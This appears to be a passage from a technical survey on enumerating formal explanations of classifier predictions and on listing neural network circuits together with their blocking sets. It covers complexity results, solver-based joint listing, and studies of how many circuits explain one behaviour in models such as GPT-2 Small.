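The order guarantees that every printed set is subset-minimal. The last feature added has the smallest drop in the set, and the total was too low without it. Removing any other feature would lower the total by at least as much. If the search started from the smallest drop instead, the first set to exceed 7 would be {x₅, x₄, x₃, x₂}, in which x₅ is unnecessary.

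Every branch the search enters contains at least one answer, so the time between answers is proportional to n. Sorting the drops at the start accounts for the n log n. The same search lists contrastive reasons, which are the subset-minimal sets whose drops add up to at least 8. In this example, the two lists happen to be identical. The search also works for naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply one probability per feature, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

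Marques-Silva and colleagues ran the algorithm on 94,174 predictions from 37 datasets, stopping at a million sufficient reasons for each. It never took more than 12 seconds, but it returned about 29,000 reasons per prediction on average. That is too many for a person to read, but a program can count how often each feature occurs in them. They used such counts to examine Anchor, a popular explanation method without guarantees. In more than 2,000 cases, Anchor's explanation contained none of the most common features.

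### Monotone classifiers

Monotone classifiers have an equally simple test for sufficiency. The test runs the model once with all the free features at their lowest values and once with all of them at their highest. If both runs give the same class, so does every input in between. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses this test in a greedy pass that finds a sufficient reason with two model calls per feature and no access to the model's internals.

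Their example is a model that grades students. The score is the higher of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional project, and a score of 9 or more earns an A. A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5. If the quiz mark could vary, the score could fall to 6.5, so the quiz mark stays fixed. The exam mark stays fixed for the same reason. Homework and the project can take any value, because the quiz and exam marks guarantee a score of at least 9. The sufficient reason is {quiz, exam}, and finding it takes eight model calls.

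Listing sufficient reasons is much harder. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether the number of sufficient reasons for a prediction is more than half the number of features in the model. They use the same construction as the proof that listing subset-minimal circuits is hard, but represent each of the formula's k variables with a pair of input features instead of a pair of neurons. Each of the k pairs is a sufficient reason for the prediction on the input where every feature is 1, and another sufficient reason exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

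Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that listing with polynomial delay is unlikely, but their theorem also rules out any output-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP. As with circuits, such an algorithm would have to stop within polynomial time if the k pairs were the whole list, so running it for that long would show whether the formula has a solution.

This argument does not apply to two kinds of listing. The first is listing sufficient and contrastive reasons together. When the formula has no solution, each contrastive reason takes one feature from each of the k pairs, so there are 2ᵏ of them. An algorithm that has to print both kinds of reason is therefore allowed exponential time on these inputs, and the theorem does not rule it out.

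The other method stops after a fixed number of reasons. If we already have r sufficient reasons, any new one must leave out at least one feature from each of them. We can try every way of leaving out one feature from each known reason and check whether the remaining features are sufficient. If they are, a greedy pass shrinks them to a new sufficient reason. With ten known reasons of three features each, we need to check at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to find an eleventh or know that there is none. This works for any model with a fast sufficiency check, including trees and decision graphs. But the work grows exponentially with r, and with 50 known reasons of two features each, it could take 2⁵⁰ checks.

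The difficulty did not arise in the paper's own tests, which covered only 169 predictions from two models. Counting both kinds, predictions had an average of 2.35 explanations for a neural network that predicts cars' fuel consumption and 9.09 for an ensemble of trees that predicts diabetes, and the authors could list them all.

### All inputs at once, or just one

For trees and decision graphs, it can be easier to list the explanations of every possible input than the explanations of one. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) proves this for decision-DNNF circuits, a class of logic circuits (not neural network circuits) that includes decision trees and the decision graphs that test each feature at most once per path. Each internal node of such a circuit is either a decision node, which tests a feature and leads to one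 of two branches, or an AND node, which combines branches that share no features.

A *prime implicant* is a subset-minimal set of feature values that forces the output to be 1. It is a sufficient reason for every input that contains those values, so a list of all the prime implicants explains every class-1 input. The list can be built up from the bottom of the circuit:

1. At an AND node, join each prime implicant of one branch with each prime implicant of the other.
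2. At a decision node for x, take each prime implicant of the x = 0 branch. If it also forces a 1 in the other branch, keep it as it is. Otherwise add the condition x = 0. Treat the x = 1 branch in the same way.
3. Add the smallest combinations that force a 1 in both branches without mentioning x.

Every prime implicant of a branch is kept in some form, so no intermediate list is longer than the final one, and the method runs in output-polynomial time. De Colnet and Marquis reach incremental polynomial time by working from the top down instead. They treat a partial list as if it were complete, work out what the list for each branch would then have to be, and continue downwards until they find a contradiction. From there, they build a missing prime implicant back up to the top.

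The bottom-up method is no longer efficient when we want the sufficient reasons for just one input. Suppose a circuit tests a feature x and then twenty pairs of other features. If x = 0, it outputs 1 when each pair contains at least one 1. If x = 1, it outputs 1 only when all forty paired features are 1. The x = 0 branch has 2²⁰ prime implicants, about a million, since each takes one feature from every pair. But the input where every feature, including x, is 1 has only one sufficient reason, fixing all forty paired features. The million prime implicants require x = 0, so they only explain other inputs.

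The method does the same work on that branch in both cases, but it outputs all million entries for the full list and only one for the single input. The single-input problem is harder because its answer can be exponentially shorter, which leaves an output-polynomial algorithm correspondingly less time. Filtering the full list can therefore take too long.

Another method might do better, but it would have to solve dualization. De Colnet and Marquis show how to turn any collection of sets into a decision tree whose sufficient reasons, for the input where every feature is 1, are the collection's minimal hitting sets. Each set gives one input on which the tree outputs 0, with the features in the set at 0 and all the others at 1. The tree outputs 1 on every other input. Fixing some features at 1 therefore guarantees class 1 exactly when the fixed features include at least one from each set, since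 only then are all the class-0 inputs excluded.

For the sets {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, the tree outputs 0 on (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The sufficient reasons for (1, 1, 1) are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, which are the two minimal hitting sets. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so the construction also shows that a minimum-size sufficient reason is hard to find in a tree.

Listing the sufficient reasons for a tree's prediction also requires only dualization. Huang and colleagues show that a tree's contrastive reasons are easy to list. The prediction changes only if the input reaches a leaf of another class, and each such leaf gives one candidate, the set of features whose values would have to change to get there. Removing candidates that contain smaller ones gives the complete list, which has no more entries than the tree has leaves. The sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of this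 list, and Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms enumerate them in quasi-polynomial time. In a decision graph, many paths can lead to the same leaf, so the list of contrastive reasons can be exponentially long, which rules out this shortcut.

The short list of contrastive reasons is sometimes enough. A feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive reason, so Huang and colleagues can identify which features matter to a tree's prediction without listing any sufficient reasons.

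Restricting the features rather than the inputs makes the problem harder still. De Colnet and Marquis consider a user who wants a prime implicant that mentions only certain features, such as those the user can observe. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard even for decision trees. The proof uses a tree in which extra features select a clause of a formula, and the tree then checks whether the other features satisfy that clause. If an implicant can't mention the extra features, its values for the other features must satisfy every clause to force a 1. The question is easy for a particular input, since we only have to check whether its values for the permitted features are sufficient.

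### Neural networks and additive models

Listing the explanations for a multilayer ReLU network's prediction is intractable for the same reason as finding one, since the list for a network that always outputs class 0 contains only the empty set. A user with a verifier can still find one explanation with the greedy pass, which takes one verification query per feature, but no ordering of the features makes the search for the others as simple as it is in a linear classifier.

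Additive models lie between the two. An additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results, so its score is

β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

In a *neural additive model*, each fᵢ is a small neural network with a single input. The functions can be as complicated as we like, but the features never interact.

The method for linear classifiers needs only the drop for each feature, which here is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the lowest value that fᵢ can take. With the drops, we can find a smallest sufficient reason or list all the sufficient reasons as before. The only hard part is finding the lowest values. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show how much this difficulty depends on the inputs and the functions. If each feature has a fixed, small number of possible values, we can try them all, whatever the functions are. If the functions are splines, which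 are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, we can use calculus to find the lowest values even for continuous inputs.

For neural additive models with continuous inputs, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is again coNP-complete. Even a network with one input can be this hard to analyse, because a single number with many digits can encode the values of many binary variables, and a network can extract them. The additive structure still helps in finding a minimum-size sufficient reason. Polynomially many calls to an NP oracle are enough, whereas the problem is Σ₂-complete for ordinary networks.

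Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turn this into a practical algorithm. It lets each feature vary within a small distance of its value in the input, and has two stages:

1. For each small network separately, use verification queries to narrow down its lowest value. Stop when the estimates are precise enough to rank the features by their drops. The networks can run in parallel, and features with nearly equal drops need the most queries.
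2. Use binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features have to be fixed. This takes about log₂ n queries to the whole model.

The result is a minimum-size sufficient reason. For an ordinary network, the greedy pass needs n queries to the whole model and guarantees only a subset-minimal sufficient reason.

The ranking also makes the number of queries needed for listing feasible, although the paper does not pursue this. The search for linear classifiers checks whether the features fixed so far are sufficient and whether they would be if all the undecided ones were fixed too. A verification query can do either check. With the features ranked, the search needs at most about 2n queries between one sufficient reason and the next, though each query can still take exponential time in the worst case.

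These advantages depend on the model treating each feature separately. An additive model of two binary features cannot compute their XOR, so many additive models in use include some functions of two features. Bassan and colleagues leave the complexity of such models to future work, but the graph-splitting problem that Froese and colleagues proved NP-complete can be used to show that sufficiency becomes hard to check. The total weight between the two groups is a sum with one function of two binary features for each edge. If a model outputs class 1 when this total is positive, then the empty set is a sufficient reason for the all-zero input exactly when no split has a positive total.

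## Listing circuits together with the sets that break them

The sufficient and contrastive reasons for a prediction are each other's minimal hitting sets, so a complete list of one kind determines the other. Circuits have the same relationship with blocking sets, the sets of components that every faithful circuit intersects. One list can be far longer than the other, so a researcher who cannot list a network's circuits may still be able to list its blocking sets.

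### Two lists that determine each other

If the test is monotone, meaning that adding components never makes a passing circuit fail, one run shows whether a set B is a blocking set. The run ablates B and keeps everything else. If the remaining network passes, it is a faithful circuit that avoids B, so B is not a blocking set. If it fails, every circuit inside it also fails, so every faithful circuit contains something from B and B is a blocking set.

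The duality has a short proof:

1. By definition, a circuit that passes shares a component with every blocking set.
2. If a circuit C fails, the components outside C form a blocking set, because ablating them leaves C. C has nothing in common with that set, so C is not a hitting set.
3. The passing circuits are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the blocking sets, and the subset-minimal circuits are the minimal hitting sets.
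4. In the other direction, a blocking set is by definition a hitting set of the faithful circuits. The minimal blocking sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal circuits.

Hadad and colleagues prove the corresponding statement about size, that a smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a minimum-size circuit.

Suppose 40 components form 20 pairs, and a behaviour needs at least one component from each pair. A minimal circuit picks one component per pair, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. A minimal blocking set is a single pair, so there are only 20. At one second per test, checking every circuit would take 12 days. The 20 pairs contain the same information as the full list of circuits. From them we can tell that the smallest circuit has 20 components and that no single component is indispensable. We can also use them to build circuits without testing the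 network again.

The numbers are reversed if any one intact pair is enough for the behaviour. The 20 pairs are then the minimal circuits, and a blocking set has to damage at least one component in every pair, which gives 1,048,576 minimal blocking sets. Whether a complete list is feasible therefore depends on whether we list circuits or blocking sets, because spare copies of a component multiply the number of circuits, while alternative routes to the same output multiply the number of blocking sets.

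| What the behaviour needs | Minimal circuits | Minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|
| One component from each of 20 pairs | 1,048,576, of 20 components each | 20, of 2 components each |
| Both components of any one of 20 pairs | 20, of 2 components each | 1,048,576, of 20 components each |
| Either of two routes, each needing one component from each of two pairs | 8, of 2 components each | 4, of 4 components each |

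The last row combines spare copies with a backup route. It belongs to a family of examples by Gurvich and Khachiyan, and Elbassioni uses this family to prove lower bounds. The next member of the family has 32 components, with 128 minimal circuits and 64 minimal blocking sets. Both lists are short compared with the roughly four billion subsets of 32 components.

### Listing both kinds with a solver

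A logic solver can help to build both lists at once. Liffiton and others developed this scheme, called MARCO, to find minimal contradictory subsets of logical constraints. In their 2021 paper on monotone classifiers, Marques-Silva and colleagues adapted it to list sufficient and contrastive reasons:

1. Ask the solver for any way of dividing the features into fixed and free ones that meets all the conditions recorded so far. At the start there are no conditions.
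2. Check whether the fixed features are sufficient. For a monotone classifier this takes two runs of the model, at the lowest and highest values of the free features.
3. If they are sufficient, shrink them to a sufficient reason with a greedy pass and print it. Record the condition that at least one of its features must be free from now on.
4. If they are not, the free features can change the prediction. Shrink the free set to a contrastive reason and print it. Record the condition that at least one of its features must be fixed from now on.
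5. Stop when no division meets all the conditions.

Their example is the student-grade model described earlier, applied to the same student, who gets an A.

| Solver call | Features left free | Lowest and highest grade | Reason printed | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | homework | A and A | sufficient: {quiz, exam} | free the quiz or the exam |
| 2 | quiz, project | C and A | contrastive: {quiz} | fix the quiz |
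| 3 | exam, homework | E and A | contrastive: {exam} | fix the exam |
| 4 | no division possible | – | – | – |

The run finds three explanations with four solver calls and 20 evaluations of the model. In general, the scheme needs one solver call per explanation, plus one to confirm that the list is complete.

The algorithm never prints a sufficient reason twice, because each new division frees at least one feature of every sufficient reason already listed. It also cannot miss one. Suppose X is an unlisted sufficient reason, and consider the division that fixes X and frees everything else. X contains no other sufficient reason because it is minimal, and the free features contain no contrastive reason because X is sufficient. This division therefore meets every condition, so the solver cannot yet have reported that no divisions are left. The same argument works for contrastive reasons.

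In the 2021 tests, run on a laptop, listing all the explanations of a prediction took 106 seconds on average for the fuel-consumption network and 16 seconds for the diabetes model. Running the models took nearly all of that time, and everything else, including the solver, took less than a tenth of a second per prediction.

The complete lists also made it possible to check Anchor, the method without guarantees mentioned earlier. An explanation is correct exactly when it contains a sufficient reason. By this standard, Anchor's explanations were wrong for 64.1% of 39 predictions by a bankruptcy model and 18.8% of 69 predictions by the diabetes model. Anchor also ran the bankruptcy model 1,217 times per explanation and the diabetes model 2,967 times, compared with 24 and 16 times for the greedy pass.

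The solver needed very little computation in these tests, because each explanation adds one condition and the average prediction had fewer than ten explanations. It may also handle much longer lists. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) reports that modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses. Step 2 usually takes more computation, because few models have such a fast test for sufficiency.

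### Neural networks within a bounded distance

For a multilayer network, step 2 requires a verification query. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses the same scheme with a verifier, and requires an explanation to hold only for inputs within a chosen distance of the original.

This can make explanations much shorter. Their example is a classifier that outputs class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), if there is no limit on how much the input can change, the only sufficient reason contains all three features, because x₂ or x₃ could be huge if left free. But if the changes can add up to at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, since x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3. {x₁} is also the only contrastive reason, because moving x₁ to 0 or 2 changes the class. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that sufficient and contrastive reasons remain each other's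 minimal hitting sets under the restriction.

Izza and Marques-Silva listed 100 contrastive reasons per image for two networks. This took 253 seconds on average for traffic signs and 7,133 seconds for handwritten digits. Each reason requires many queries because the method must shrink the free set until it is minimal. Binary search saves queries only if the minimal set is small. For one handwritten-digit network, the reasons averaged 186 of the image's 784 pixels, and binary search made 1,235 queries on average, more than the 784 that a greedy pass would need. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore also developed a method that runs up to 30 queries in parallel.

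The reasons overlapped heavily. For a traffic sign, the 100 reasons averaged 59 pixels each but used only 160 different pixels in total. The paper measures a pixel's importance by the share of listed reasons that contain it. Since nobody knows how many reasons there are, these shares partly reflect which reasons the solver found first.

### What joint listing can guarantee

A logic solver may take exponential time on a single call, but each call in this scheme only has to decide whether some division frees part of every listed sufficient reason and fixes part of every listed contrastive reason. This is the duality test from the discussion of minimal hitting sets, which Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms solve in quasi-polynomial time.

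Gurvich and Khachiyan used this in the 1990s to show that both families can be generated jointly in *incremental quasi-polynomial time*, meaning that the time to produce the first k answers grows quasi-polynomially with k and the size of the input. For circuits, the method works as follows:

1. Give the duality test the circuits and blocking sets found so far. If it reports that they are complete, stop.
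2. Otherwise it returns a set X that contains none of the known circuits but intersects every known blocking set.
3. Run the faithfulness test on X. If X passes, shrink it to a new minimal circuit. If X fails, the components outside X form a blocking set, which a greedy pass shrinks to a new minimal one.

For n components, finding each new entry takes one duality test and at most n + 1 faithfulness tests. *Minimal Conflicting Sets for the Consecutive Ones Property in ancestral genome reconstruction* (2009) applies the same theorem to conflicts in genetic data, though it credits the theorem to Fredman and Khachiyan. As that paper explains, the method needs only a yes-or-no test for a monotone property. It would therefore work with any monotone faithfulness test.

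An algorithm that gets information about the network only from the test cannot use far fewer tests, even if it has to list only one of the families. Suppose it never tests some minimal circuit C. If C failed and every other result stayed the same, the test would still be monotone, and the algorithm would get the same results. But C would no longer be a circuit, and the components outside C would form a new minimal blocking set, so both lists would change. The same argument applies to each maximal set of components that fails the test, which is the whole network minus a minimal blocking set. The algorithm therefore has to run at least one test for every entry in both lists to guarantee that either list is correct.

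In the first 20-pair network, an algorithm can find the 20 blocking sets with 820 tests, one for each of the 40 single components and each of the 780 ways of choosing two. But proving that there are no minimal blocking sets with more than two components takes at least 1,048,596 tests. An algorithm can do this with fewer tests only if it also uses the structure of the model, as Huang and colleagues do for decision trees when they read the contrastive reasons directly from the leaves.

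Listing one family alone can therefore take far longer than its size suggests. For the monotone classifiers built from formulas with no solution, a joint algorithm might print the k sufficient reasons early, but it would have to print all 2ᵏ contrastive reasons before it could confirm that there were no more sufficient reasons.

Sometimes only one of the two families is hard to list. *Dual Bounded Generation* (2024) reports this for systems of linear constraints, such as limits on the weight, volume and cost of a load. One can list the maximal loads that respect every limit in quasi-polynomial time, but listing the minimal overloads incrementally is NP-hard. There are never many more minimal overloads than maximal loads, so a joint algorithm looking for maximal loads spends little time on overloads. One looking for overloads may spend far longer on maximal loads, because a system with few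 minimal overloads can have exponentially many maximal loads. If ablating components used up several fixed allowances, as adding items to a load does, the minimal circuits would be easier to list than the minimal blocking sets, even when there were more circuits than blocking sets.

### Searching for blocking sets by size

Hadad and colleagues use the duality to look for a single circuit of minimum size, without completing either list. Their algorithm tests small sets first:

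1. Take every single component, then every pair, then every triple, and so on. Skip any set that contains a blocking set already found.
2. Patch only the components in the set, and test the rest of the network. If it fails, record the set as a blocking set.
3. After finishing each size, compute a smallest hitting set of the recorded sets. This is NP-hard, but optimisation solvers often do it quickly in practice.
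4. Test the hitting set as a circuit. If it passes, stop. Otherwise move on to the next size, up to a chosen limit.

Every faithful circuit must intersect every recorded set, so none can be smaller than the hitting set in step 3. Its size is therefore a lower bound on circuit size even if the search stops early, and the bound never falls as the search records more sets. If the hitting set passes the test, it is a faithful circuit of minimum size.

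The algorithm works well when the behaviour needs one component from each of 20 pairs. No single component is a blocking set, but the search records all 20 pairs when it tests sets of two. The smallest hitting set takes one component from each pair and passes the test, so the algorithm finds one of the million smallest circuits and proves that no smaller one exists, with fewer than 900 tests. When any one intact pair is enough, the search finds nothing until it reaches sets of 20 components, of which there are about 138 billion. A search with a low size limit can fail even when there is only one backup route. In the eight-component network from the table, every blocking set has four components, so a search that stops at three gives a lower bound of zero, although the smallest circuit has two components.

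The number of candidates grows quickly with the size limit. A network with 64 components has

64 + 2,016 + 41,664 = 43,744

sets of at most three components, and allowing a fourth adds 635,376 more. Skipping sets that contain a known blocking set helps, but only moderately. If ten single components turn out to be blocking sets, 26,299 candidates remain in total. The edges of GPT-2 Small form more than five trillion triples.

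Hadad and colleagues tested the algorithm on 50 images of handwritten digits, one at a time, checking sets of at most three components. Their classifier has 34 neurons, including the ten outputs, which gives up to 6,579 candidate sets per image. Each candidate needs a verification query, which they limited to 30 seconds. Queries for sets of the same size are independent, so the team ran them in parallel on 14 workers, and the speed rose almost in proportion to the number of workers. If every query took the full 30 seconds, one image would still take almost four hours, or about 26 hours for a network with 64 components.

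No circuit in the experiment was smaller than the lower bound for its image. In some runs, the circuit from the greedy pass matched the bound, and in some the verifier certified the hitting set itself as faithful. If the test is monotone, either outcome proves that the circuit has minimum size. The method was slower than both greedy deletion and binary search.

Time limits also affect the guarantee. If a query times out, it remains unknown whether the set is a blocking set. For the lower bound to be valid, the search must record a set only when the verifier has found an actual failure, not when it was merely unable to rule one out.

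Izza and Marques-Silva describe a different way to find smallest explanations, which can be adapted to circuits. The algorithm tests a smallest hitting set of the blocking sets found so far. If the hitting set fails as a circuit, the components outside it form a blocking set, which the algorithm shrinks to a minimal one and adds to its list. The first hitting set to pass is a minimum-size circuit. The algorithm can find large blocking sets without first checking all the smaller sets. In the eight-component network, it needs at most four blocking sets. But each round depends on the previous round's result, so the algorithm is harder to run in parallel.

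A researcher who wants all the circuits could list the minimal hitting sets of the recorded sets and test each one. When the recorded sets have at most three components, this list takes only polynomial time in its length, as *Incremental complexity of a bi-objective hypergraph transversal problem* (2015) notes. The choice of algorithm matters, however. The classic method, Berge multiplication, handles one recorded set at a time and updates its whole list of hitting sets after each. Elbassioni constructs collections for which, in any order, some intermediate list becomes more than polynomially larger than the input and the final list together. (The sets in those collections are not limited to three elements.)

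### When the test is not monotone

The six-component XOR network shows how the blocking-set search can go wrong. Its output is x₂, and ablating any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output, so the search records five single-component blocking sets. Their smallest hitting set is {v₁, …, v₅}, which passes the test. The algorithm then stops and reports that no faithful circuit has fewer than five components, even though {v₁} is faithful on its own.

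The duality still holds. The true minimal blocking sets are {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁, v₄, v₅}, and their minimal hitting sets are exactly the network's five subset-minimal circuits. The same duality holds for any test. A minimal hitting set of the blocking sets must contain a passing circuit, because otherwise the components outside the hitting set would form a blocking set that it misses. That passing circuit also hits every blocking set, so by minimality it is the whole hitting set.

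Without monotonicity, a single test can no longer show that a set is blocking. Ablating v₂ breaks the network, yet {v₁} avoids v₂ and passes, so {v₂} is not blocking. Showing that a set is blocking now requires ruling out every circuit that avoids it, which is the hard problem of checking a necessary circuit. Joint listing can miss circuits for the same reason. If it tests {v₁, v₂}, which fails, it discards every circuit inside that set, including {v₁}.

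Hadad and colleagues did not establish that their test was monotone in the digit experiment, so the lower bounds could be too high. No circuit was smaller than its bound, but this is weak evidence that the bounds are correct. In the XOR network, the greedy pass also returns five components, which matches the false bound. A better check is to look for a faithful circuit that shares no component with some recorded set. Such a circuit passes the test although a larger circuit containing it fails, which proves that the test is not monotone. In the XOR network, the binary search returns such a circuit, {v₁, v₂, v₃}, which shares no component with the recorded set {v₄}.

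The bounds, including those for the 50 digits, still hold for circuits that pass the stricter test mentioned earlier, whether or not the original test is monotone. A circuit passes the stricter test only if it stays faithful whatever components we add back. If such a circuit contained no component of a recorded set, we could add back everything outside that set and get a network that already failed during the search. The stopping rule doesn't have the same guarantee, because a hitting set can pass the original test while a larger circuit that contains it fails.

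## How many circuits explain one behaviour

An algorithm that lists circuits efficiently is useful only if the list is short or if part of it is enough. Counting circuits is #P-hard in general, so researchers have had to study the question by experiment. They have searched tiny networks exhaustively and run many circuit searches on the same language model.

Two searches may return different circuits for one behaviour because several circuits pass the same faithfulness test, or because the searches used different tests. Only circuits that pass the same test should be listed together, so the two explanations need separate evidence.

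### Small networks searched completely

In 2025, Méloux and others trained small networks to compute Boolean functions and went through every candidate explanation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the two strategies they used:

- Start with circuits. Find every circuit that reproduces the network without error, then work out which arrangements of logic gates could describe it.
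- Start with algorithms. Take an arrangement of logic gates that computes the function, then look for parts of the network that behave like its steps when researchers intervene on them.

Both strategies gave many explanations. A single network had several error-free circuits, a single circuit had several readings as logic gates, and several algorithms matched the same network. These numbers rose steeply with network size. Ten circuits with ten readings each make a hundred explanations, so a complete list of circuits would still leave the readings of each to be found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that many circuits that were both faithful and minimal were still incompatible with one another.

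*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines what increases the number of equivalent circuits, again in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more of them. Training methods that encourage sparse weights were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Simpler tasks led to a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits. This is discouraging because circuit researchers tend to study simple behaviours.

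A later series of posts on the forum LessWrong applied increasingly strict tests to every circuit in a tiny network trained to compute XOR. A circuit here is a set of neurons and a choice of connections between them. Several circuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and noisy or extreme inputs could not separate the two best sets of neurons. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, interventions on neurons inside the circuit slightly favoured one of these sets. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swapping activations between two inputs, to see what the rest of the network could do without the circuit, clearly favoured the same set. But several ways of connecting those neurons still had identical scores, so even a complete search of a network with a handful of neurons did not identify a single best circuit.

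### Many circuits under one test

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, kept the test the same and searched GPT-2 Small for circuits that overlap as little as possible. Their main task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The search uses gradients to decide which of the model's 32,491 edges to keep, and sets the others to zero. After finding a circuit, it adds a penalty for reusing the same edges, which steers the next run towards different ones.

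Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, which is 4.1% of all the edges that appear in at least one of them. On eight other benchmarks, most of them about grammar, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance and conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core. That conclusion seems too strong. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, half as many as the real pair. Twenty IOI circuits, averaging 929 edges each, had 11 edges in common, whereas 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have none. With only those 11 edges, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

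Within the 11, Chen and colleagues found a path of three edges, from the input through the first MLP (a feed-forward layer) to one attention head and on to the output. It has 86.7% accuracy by itself. They then removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
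| all three | 31.2% |

None of the three edges is indispensable, but each pair acts as a blocking set, so if the test is monotone, every faithful circuit must contain at least two of them. The circuits could therefore still share a mechanism, even though they have no essential edge among these three. That mechanism depends on the choice of prompts, though. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three edges.

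They also prove that large models should contain alternative circuits with little overlap. The proof assumes that each edge adds its own contribution to the output, at least approximately. GPT-2 Small has more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ sets of 1,000 edges. If we divide each of the 768 coordinates of its output vector into 100 steps, there are only 10¹⁵³⁶ distinguishable totals, so many sets must have nearly the same total. When the right answer scores clearly above the others, such small differences do not change which answer ranks first. The argument is weakest where contributions do not add up, as when one component's effect depends on another's output.

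Researchers already knew about backup heads, which take over when someone ablates the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because all of the circuits are active in normal operation. The evidence is indirect. Each circuit ran with everything else set to zero, which is not normal operation, and the search could adjust thousands of switches until the circuit produced the right name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that circuit discovery can return plausible circuits even from networks with random weights, so some of the variety may come from the search rather than the model.

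Makou and colleagues found a variety of circuits without penalising overlap between them. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, and should predict D. They ran ACDC, the greedy edge-deletion method described earlier, three times on each of five kinds of prompt. Four kinds used words from one frequency band, from rare to common, and the fifth mixed them. The circuits from repeated runs on fresh prompts of the same kind overlapped by 79.5% in the smallest model but only 38.5% in the largest.

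These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Edges that ACDC had selected for only one kind of prompt raised accuracy on the other kinds by 81% to 97% as much as they raised it on their own kind. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The circuits for those two rules differed in function as well as structure.

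Researchers have concluded that the circuit ACDC finds is one of many interchangeable ones. If so, there are far fewer mechanisms than circuits. But an algorithm that lists every circuit can't use this to save time, because it treats two circuits that differ by one unimportant edge as separate answers.

None of these studies estimates how many circuits a language model has, and repeated searches are a poor way to find out. If 20 independent runs give 20 different circuits, and every circuit is equally likely to be found, we can infer only that there are probably more than about 60.

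### Different circuits under different tests

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much a circuit depends on the analyst's choices. It kept the model (GPT-2 Small) and task (IOI) fixed and varied seven of these choices, including the search objective, the kind of ablation, the metric and the random seed. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and 3,218 of these circuits were distinct. The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%.

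Much of the reason that overlap is only 4% is simply that the circuits differ in size, though the figure resembles the one from *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Mahale's circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges. By his counts for each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs. Such a pair cannot overlap by more than 4%, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

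The metrics also measure different things. Just over half of the combinations that produced a circuit used comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit degrades the behaviour. Sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. A set that scores well on comprehensiveness is closer to a blocking set than to a circuit, and there is no reason to expect the two to look alike.

Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, saying whether the behaviour depends on early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves. Two analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, put the behaviour in early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, put it in late layers. Standardising the metric helped more than any other single choice, but two analyses still disagreed 59.4% of the time.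 When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The 27.1% figure is the best measure of real disagreement about location, and it is still high for evidence that a second analyst should be able to reproduce.

He also found that his circuits succeeded on the same prompts hardly more often than their accuracies alone would predict, which he takes as evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable. But a third of his circuits have only ten edges, and accuracy was as low as 51%, about the same as guessing. Circuits that barely perform the task aren't evidence about whether good ones are interchangeable. His more accurate circuits are stronger evidence, since they too made their mistakes on different prompts.

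A circuit can depend more on the search method than on the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares two methods that score components using gradients or similar signals. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

### Tightening the test

If too many circuits pass a test, one response is to make the test stricter. Chen and colleagues report that this worked for IOI circuits found with a search method called Edge Pruning. The least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the name right, and by 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

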